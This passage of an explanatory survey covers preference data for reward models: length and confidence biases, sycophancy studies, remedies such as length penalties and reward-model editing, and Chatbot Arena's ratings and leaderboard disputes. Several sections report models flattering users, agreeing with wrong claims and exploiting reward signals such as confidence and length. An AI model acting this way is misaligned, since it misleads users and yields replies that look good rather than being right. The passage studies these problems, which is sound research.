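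RM-Bench avoids this difficulty because its labels don't come from votes. In its chat pairs, for example, the wrong reply contains a deliberately inserted error. In its hard comparisons, where the wrong reply is longer or more heavily formatted, the same five models averaged 85% on safety questions but only 26% on chat, the category closest to everyday help.

### Confidence and polish

HH-RLHF's crowdworkers often preferred replies with dead web links, perhaps because such links can make an answer look researched. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording has a similar effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

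Crowdworkers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for overall quality, while a separate group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did.

The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of replies that each group marked as factually wrong:

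| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors when the wording was more confident, although the instructions had asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 replies in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be.

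Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, because good replies may sound more assured. Raters liked cautious replies least, but the instruction to be cautious had also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The error counts are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone themselves and could compare the counts with their own checks.

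### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human preference data contributes to sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on those features predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

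Researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each false reply as the most convincing of 4,096.

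Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when it began. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced two of the three kinds measured. The paper therefore supports a weaker claim than the popular one that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the matter is open. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, takes this into account. One of its test prompts, written for a different part of the study, comes from a student whose college essay relies on an unsupported statistic. Telling the student that the essay is on the right track would be inappropriate agreement, whereas it would be fine to confirm a statistic that was correct.

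The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. They kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge whether each claim was valid and to rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

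| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap** | **+10.6%** | **+8.6%** | **+1.5%** |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | -2.3% |

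Preferred replies were more agreeable in all three datasets, but much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more validating reply, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. So the preference for agreement depends on who judges, what they read and what researchers ask them to do.

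A small difference such as -2.3% may be no different from zero, because the paper includes any category with more than 100 pairs, and at that size the margin of error would be about ±14 points. Community Alignment's annotators don't always resist flattery. Among those in the United States, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1%. The choice of grader matters less for the overall result. The gap was also positive in every dataset when two other language models did the grading, although grades for individual replies often differed between models.

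Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often exactly one reply in a pair agreed inappropriately with the user. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred reply did so in 8.8% of pairs, and only the other reply did so in 6.4%, a gap of 2.3 points (the percentages are rounded). They take such small gaps as evidence against the idea that annotators generally reward flattery.

But the gap is small partly because 84.8% of pairs were ties on this measure, and a reward model can't learn anything about inappropriate agreement from ties. Among the pairs that differed, annotators chose the inappropriately agreeable reply 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. For comparison, the longer reply won about 56% of WebGPT's pairs, and that was enough to produce a reward model that strongly preferred longer replies.

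The Meta study therefore narrows the 2023 claim without refuting it. It found no general preference for flattery, and almost no net preference for inappropriate agreement in Community Alignment. The other two datasets still contain such a preference, which a reward model could learn. The researchers also point out that even correct labels could cause trouble, because if most of the claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model can learn to reward agreement without learning to check the claim. They did not train any models on these labels, so whether this happens is an open question.

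Language models used in place of human annotators can also favour agreement because of the instructions they are given. The same researchers had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" were to favour replies that avoid correcting users who are factually wrong. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges following these instructions, it agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result doesn't apply to every well-meant instruction.

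### Penalizing length

The most direct remedy is to subtract from the reward for each extra token. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, PPO did not raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On RLCD, the penalty shortened replies from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Rescaling the rewards during training worked better on WebGPT, where it cut the average reply from 230 to 128 tokens and the policy still won 49% of comparisons. On RLCD, rescaling lowered the win rate to 41%.

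Penalizing length can also cause new problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts and subtracted either 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The replies became shorter but more confident, and the model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

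Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a substitution. Length and confidence both increase reward, so when length is penalized, the policy relies more on confidence. A simpler explanation may also apply, since dropping qualifications makes a response shorter.

Testing the corrected reward model on held-out pairs can't rule out that one bias has replaced another, because the new bias appears only in what the policy writes after training. The researchers prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed test set, even if the true quality of every reply is known. They recommend checking the policy's replies for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness after training. They surveyed 30 published studies of such remedies, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced.

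### Balancing and relabelling the data

Researchers can also drop pairs until the chosen reply is shorter as often as it is longer. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines this with a length penalty in the reward model's own loss. Singhal and colleagues tested balancing by itself, with very different results on each dataset:

| Dataset | Length correlation, before and after | Reward model accuracy, before and after |
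|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → -0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 → -0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter replies than the SFT model and still won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, which suggests that the reward model trained without balancing had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the bias.

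Another option is to label each attribute separately. HelpSteer2 has a verbosity rating, for example, so a developer can leave verbosity out when deciding which reply wins. This works only as far as annotators can tell the attributes apart. Hosking and colleagues tested this by including replies that a model had written for a different prompt. Such replies are irrelevant but no more likely than others to be false, yet annotators marked more factual errors in them, probably because a poor first impression affected their other judgments. Asking about specific errors clearly affected the overall ratings, which followed those errors more closely when annotators had just looked for them.

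To reduce sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators, checking whether each user's claim is valid, and reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreeing with a user who should be corrected.

### Editing the reward model

Liu and colleagues correct a finished reward model instead of its training data. The model's last step is a weighted sum of many internal numbers. Their method finds the combination of these numbers that rises and falls with an attribute, such as length or sycophancy, and reduces that combination's weight. For each new dataset, it uses the replies and their scores, but not the labels, to choose which attributes to correct.

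On Arena-StyleConflict, the average accuracy of the five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, while further training on modified pairs raised it only to 37.6%. However, the shorter reply is always correct on this test, so a reward model that always chose it would score 100%. The researchers limited how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. A fuller test would also include Arena pairs in which voters preferred the longer reply.

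The policies trained with an edited reward model are more convincing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, graded their replies:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
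| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Editing reduced both the length and the sycophancy of the policies' responses. The length penalty's side effect appeared on questions with known answers, which are a stronger check on accuracy than a judge's quality grade.

### When users want longer or warmer replies

Raters often have good reason for the preferences that all these remedies treat as mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer replies up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. A fixed penalty per token applies the same rate to a reply explaining how to make sloe gin, which needs quantities and steps, as to a reply giving an air fare, which may need only a single number. Fein and colleagues therefore want to stop length from deciding between equally correct answers or helping a wrong answer win,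 but they don't aim for reward models that ignore length altogether.

Warmth is harder to judge because people may like a reply that misleads them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A high user rating is therefore poor evidence that the model was right to agree.

A reply can be warm without agreeing. An assistant can sympathize with a student about a deadline, praise the essay's argument and still say that a statistic needs a source or should be removed. A developer who wants to keep the warmth could collect pairs in which both replies are equally friendly and only one corrects the error. The labels would then train the reward model to favor the correction without penalizing a friendly tone.

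## Public votes on Chatbot Arena as a measure of user preference

Researchers from UC Berkeley and LMSYS, an open research group, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one reply, a tie, or "both bad". The site then reveals which models wrote the replies. Voters choose their own prompts and receive no pay or written guidelines. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

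### From votes to ratings

The Arena fits its votes with the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model scores each reply, whereas the Arena gives each chatbot a single rating R:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer its reply about 64% of the time, and with a 17-point lead, about 52%. Only the differences between scores matter, so in a 2025 analysis the operators fixed an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measured the others from there.

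The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C 64% of the time. This prediction can be wrong if voters compared A and B mostly on essay questions but B and C mostly on programming.

### The votes and the voters

Chatbot Arena's operators have released several batches of votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) covers 33,000 conversations, and LMSYS (2024) released another 55,000 for a contest in predicting votes. The operators, then called LMArena (2025), released the largest of the three, with about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. These conversations are in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page lists 128,287 comparisons among 53 models.

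Each record includes the full conversation and one of the four outcomes. Ordinary preference pairs have no equivalent of "both bad", so researchers lose that information when they keep only the votes with a winner.

About 70% of the votes in the 2025 release are the first in their session. If the visitor continues, the site picks two new models and gives both the winning reply from the previous round as context. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but the drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous winning reply. A later vote therefore partly measures how well a model continues from another model's reply, which ordinary users rarely ask it to do.

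Usually only one member of the public judges each pair of responses on Chatbot Arena, and that person may not know the subject, whereas at least three qualified raters judge each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. However, Arena voters are more likely to care about the answer than crowdworkers who are paid to think of questions.

Arena voters aren't typical users, because they chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the Arena, reports that developers are overrepresented among them and that many voters may ask puzzles such as how many r's are in "strawberry". The audit cites a count of the 33,000 conversations that found dozens of questions about Star Trek and none mentioning Chaucer. The Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents.

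Many prompts are also repeats. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that the Arena had sent to Cohere, the AI company where many of them work, and found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the collection by about 20%. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter, strengthened in July 2025, that limits the effect of repeats on the ranking by dropping votes on overly common prompts, about 10% of all votes. Another filter drops votes on conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name.

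### Style control

Voters can reward length and formatting just as paid annotators can. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added these features to the rating model:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here β is a model's strength, and each z measures how the two replies differ in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature sways voters. The regression estimates every β and γ together, then ranks the models by β alone.

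Each difference is divided by the total for the two replies, so a 20-token difference becomes 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1020) but 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60). LMSYS then normalized these values so that the coefficients could be compared. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature had one above 0.031. If two models were equally strong and their replies had the same formatting, a reply one standard deviation longer on this scale would win 56% of votes, since σ(0.249) is 0.56.

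That was enough to rearrange the August 2024 ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus before style control and one place below it after. The "formatting only" column also partly reflects length, because long replies tend to have more lists. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

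LMSYS warned that the method can't establish cause. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, it may attribute some of the benefit of useful detail to length. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. None of these terms directly measures agreement with the user, which Arena voters also tended to reward.

### The Llama 4 episode

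In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta had released. That score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a DeepLearning.AI news report.

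In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had optimized this one for chat.

LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's replies as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

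The votes for the experimental version were real, so Meta had made a chatbot that Arena visitors liked, but the score didn't apply to the model that developers could use. The gap of about 30 places between the two versions shows how far customizing a model for human preference can raise its ranking, although nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the gap came from style without details of the training.

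### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh and colleagues published their audit later that month. They combined records of about 2 million battles, involving 243 models from 42 providers, with battles they had collected from the site themselves. The paper discloses that Cohere's models compete on the Arena. The researchers make three main complaints.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 anonymous models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main Arena. A provider could privately test many versions, see their scores, and release only the highest-scoring one. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

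Some models appear on Chatbot Arena far more often than others. Some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. The researchers also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although the operators had officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ratings if visitors' questions change. In one simulation with four models, model D usually lost to model B on one kind of task but beat it on another. Removing D before the second kind became common changed the order of the other models.

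Providers that run their own models see the prompts the Arena sends them, and some receive far more than others. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Prompts from one month help developers prepare for the next, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

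Suppose a company tests two equally good versions of a model. Both deserve a rating of 1200, but by chance each scores either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability. If the company publishes the higher score, it publishes 1210 three times out of four and 1190 only when both versions are unlucky. The average published score is

$$0.75 \times 1210 + 0.25 \times 1190 = 1205$$

The company gains 5 points without improving anything. A competitor that tests one version gets 1200 on average.

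Singh and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with 95% margins of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. These margins imply a standard error of about 11. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 2 identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, the highest of 10 about 17, and the highest of 27 about 22.

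More votes reduce this error, but a company's versions usually aren't identical. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions adds about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. For a gain of 50 points, the 20 measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27, well above the voting error in the Aya test. Most of the gain would then come from real differences in how often the versions win votes.

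### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these points:

- **The policy was open.** LMArena says it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. Any provider may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and large labs submit more because they develop more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.
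- **The boost is small.** LMArena says the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would score about 11 points too high, and the excess would disappear as new votes came in.
- **The identical copies didn't differ.** Their confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise.
- **Open models get a fair share.** LMArena puts it at 40.9% of the Arena, compared with the 8.8% it attributes to the paper.
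- **The best models appear more often for a reason.** Showing them more makes the site better for visitors.

The dispute over open models is largely about which models count as open. The smaller figure covers only models whose developers also release their training materials. If open-weight models are included, the paper's estimate is 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies could be noise, since it is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But overlapping intervals don't resolve the complaint about selection, because a company that publishes its best score benefits from this noise.

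New votes gradually remove that benefit. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and a score 11 points too high, another 9,000 unbiased votes would reduce the excess to under 3 points. But with 27 attempts, a company can also find the version that best suits Arena visitors, and new votes don't remove that real advantage. LMArena sees no reason to remove it, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That defence works only as far as Arena votes reflect what people want from a chatbot elsewhere.

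### Rules and ownership in 2026

The operators had promised clearer rules, and they adopted some of the audit's recommendations. The right-hand column comes from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of 30 April 2026:

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Arena shares private results only with the provider |
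| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Providers may test several, subject to capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| List every retired model | A public list records them |
| Show models where the ratings are most uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |

Since September 2025, a model tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes. A provider that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena still gives providers conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models, so the concern about unequal access to data remains.

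The operators have also changed their calculations. In July 2025, they began giving less weight to matchups that occur often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September, they began filtering out people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into battles partway through. These votes are probably closer to everyday use, since the person came to chat, and the prompts tend to be longer and harder. They also introduced biases towards the reply on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the rating model for each bias.

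The academic project is now a venture-backed company. It changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* reports that the company announced a funding round that month, led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California. By October its valuation had reached $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

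Arena's income comes from a paid evaluation service with annualized revenue of $100 million, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. AI developers are likely customers, which would give Arena a commercial interest in good relations with companies it ranks. This makes outside checks more important, though it isn't evidence of favouritism. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, which allows a partial check.

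The public ranking is still prominent. In late October 2026, the text leaderboard applied style control by default and ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena now also ranks models on other evidence, such as whether people download the files an AI agent makes for them.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from the Arena's data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared the models' replies to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

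| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. According to the paper, this suggests that the benefit is specific to the Arena. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site.

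MMLU is also a weak test of whether the gain carries over, because a model can get better at conversation without gaining knowledge. A third set of prompts, from users of an ordinary chatbot, would have been more informative. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of the Arena's prompts from that of its replies. The replies came from many models, some probably stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model, and imitating them could help on any chat test.

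The 2024 Tülu study by Ivison and colleagues used the votes themselves as preference labels. The researchers removed ties and conversations with more than one turn, which left 20,465 pairs from the 2023 release and 34,269 from the 2024 release. They then trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model on each set with DPO:

| Training data | Instruction following | Safety | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
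| SFT only | 44.2 | 91.8 | 45.1 |
| 2023 votes | 50.8 | 67.3 | 45.9 |
| 2024 votes | 50.7 | 58.1 | 37.7 |

No other human-labelled dataset in the study raised the instruction-following score above 45.4. Training on the votes clearly improves a model's results on this kind of test, though two of the three tests in the category use an LLM judge that may favour the same kinds of answers as the voters.

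The safety score combines two tests. One counts toxic replies to prompts designed to provoke hateful statements about particular groups. The other checks whether the model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar. Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena voters generally prefer more toxic replies. Voters' dislike of refusals could also contribute, because a visitor who asks for something unsafe is likely to vote for the model that provides it.

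The size of the drop in safety depended on the training method. With PPO, the 2023 votes lowered safety to 79.4 instead of 67.3, and instruction following still reached 49.7. HH-RLHF, which includes separate comparisons for harmlessness, raised safety slightly to 93.1 with DPO but improved instruction following by only 1.2 points.

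## How annotators' choices compare with real users' satisfaction and success

A Chatbot Arena vote comes from the person who asked the question, so it is closer to real use than most annotators' labels. But the visitor votes after reading the replies and before acting on them. Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot to move a flight from Thursday to Friday. Researchers could judge the chatbot by any of four quantities:

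| Quantity | What it might look like here |
|---|---|
| An annotator's choice | Someone who reads the conversation later prefers the reply that explains the fare rules |
| The user's choice | The customer sees two replies and picks the one that promises a free change |
| The user's satisfaction | At the end of the chat, the customer gives it 6 out of 7 |
| Task success | The airline's records still have the customer on Thursday's flight |

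Preference datasets record one of the first two quantities, while claims that a training method makes a chatbot more helpful usually concern the last two. The first and last quantities can be weakly correlated even if each quantity is fairly strongly correlated with the next. For example, if each had a correlation of 0.7 with the next and they were linked only through this chain, the correlation between annotators' choices and success would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

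### Who is asked

Annotators' choices can differ from users' choices because they are different people. To study this, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United States and the United Kingdom. They asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the best one. The researchers instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length wouldn't decide the scores.

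The ranking of the models depended on whose scores the researchers counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in the unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 participants.

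No model came close to pleasing everyone. When US participants saw the most popular model's reply next to three others, they gave it the top score at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for the whole US sample. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose models that were slightly better on average for the whole population than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for non-white participants.

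PRISM probably overstates how much people disagree about everyday help, since its researchers steered two thirds of the conversations towards values and controversy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead used 60 ordinary prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

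Each person saw 20 of the prompts, with four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies to differ in values. On some prompts, for example, one reply leaned towards reason and social change, one towards religion and tradition, and one fell in between. On others, the replies contrasted self-expression with economic or physical security. The fourth reply was an ordinary one from Llama 3.3 70B.

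In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The English replies of 21 leading models almost all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. But the main analysis excludes cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, so it doesn't show that the other 59% would be unhappy with what chatbots normally write.

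The models' similarity matters for preference datasets because annotators' choices can reveal a disagreement only if the replies differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every reply in the dataset is secular, the labels can't show who would have preferred a faith-based one. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

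The researchers then tried to train models towards each of the four values, using GPT-4o to choose the reply in each pair that fitted the value better. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies won only about half of their comparisons with the models they started from, while those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied replies won about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment tests whether the replies differ enough to learn from but doesn't measure whether people would like the trained models.

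Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about a single prompt. HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt and doesn't record which annotator gave which label.

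Annotators' role can also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that high stakes for the user roughly doubled the preference for agreeable replies among Arena voters but nearly removed it among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers.

### One reward for three groups

Pooling the labels of people who disagree can produce a reward that fits none of them. Suppose three equally large groups judge four replies to the message about a loss:

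| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Religious comfort | Brief sympathy | Secular comfort | Practical advice |
| Group 2 | Secular comfort | Brief sympathy | Practical advice | Religious comfort |
| Group 3 | Practical advice | Brief sympathy | Religious comfort | Secular comfort |

Brief sympathy beats each of the other three replies by two groups to one. Those three form a cycle, each beating one and losing to another by the same margin, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores. The best fit scores brief sympathy 0.69 higher than the rest, because σ(0.69) is two thirds, the share of groups that prefer it in each comparison.

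A policy that maximizes this reward will give everybody brief sympathy, which is everybody's second choice. That may still be a decent compromise if the developer can offer only one default.

The result also depends on how many annotators come from each group. If 70% came from group 1, religious comfort would get the highest score, and group 2 would receive the reply it likes least. A developer could avoid this by training a separate reward model for each group, but only if the dataset shows how to group the labels, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

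### Users as annotators

A company with millions of users could avoid unrepresentative annotators by collecting labels from its users. OpenAI, for example, sometimes shows ChatGPT users two replies and asks which is better. Users know what they meant by their question and often know the subject, but nobody checks whether they read both replies before choosing.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless ones. The company generates the two replies with two different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's reply more often, while a careless user picks at random:

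$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model's reply}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here p is the probability that a fully attentive user would pick that reply, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (always guessing) to 1. Suppose p averages 0.74. A user with an η of 0.98 would pick the stronger model's reply in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an η of 0.2 in about 27.

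The votes alone can't determine both a user's attentiveness and p, the probability that the stronger model's reply is better. Someone who picks that model's reply 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if the reply is better only 60% of the time, or could be guessing on most questions, if it is always better. Cai and Li therefore assume that the company knows the average p, which experts could estimate from a few dozen comparisons. An algorithm called expectation-maximization then estimates each user's attentiveness from the votes and a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats.

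In their main experiments, Cai and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, once on all the votes and once on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original in all four comparisons, by 1 to 6 points. In one setting, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts rose from 58% to 64%. When the same model wrote both replies, filtering had no effect, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

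All the users in these experiments were simulated. A reward model supplied the attentive votes, and the rest were random. The results therefore show that the method can detect random clicking, but not how common it is or how real users behave.

Real users may also have different tastes. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would look careless, and the filter would discard their votes. The main experiments assume that all attentive users favour the stronger model equally often, which PRISM gives good reason to doubt. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users first, but the company would need enough votes to identify the groups.

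### How satisfied users are

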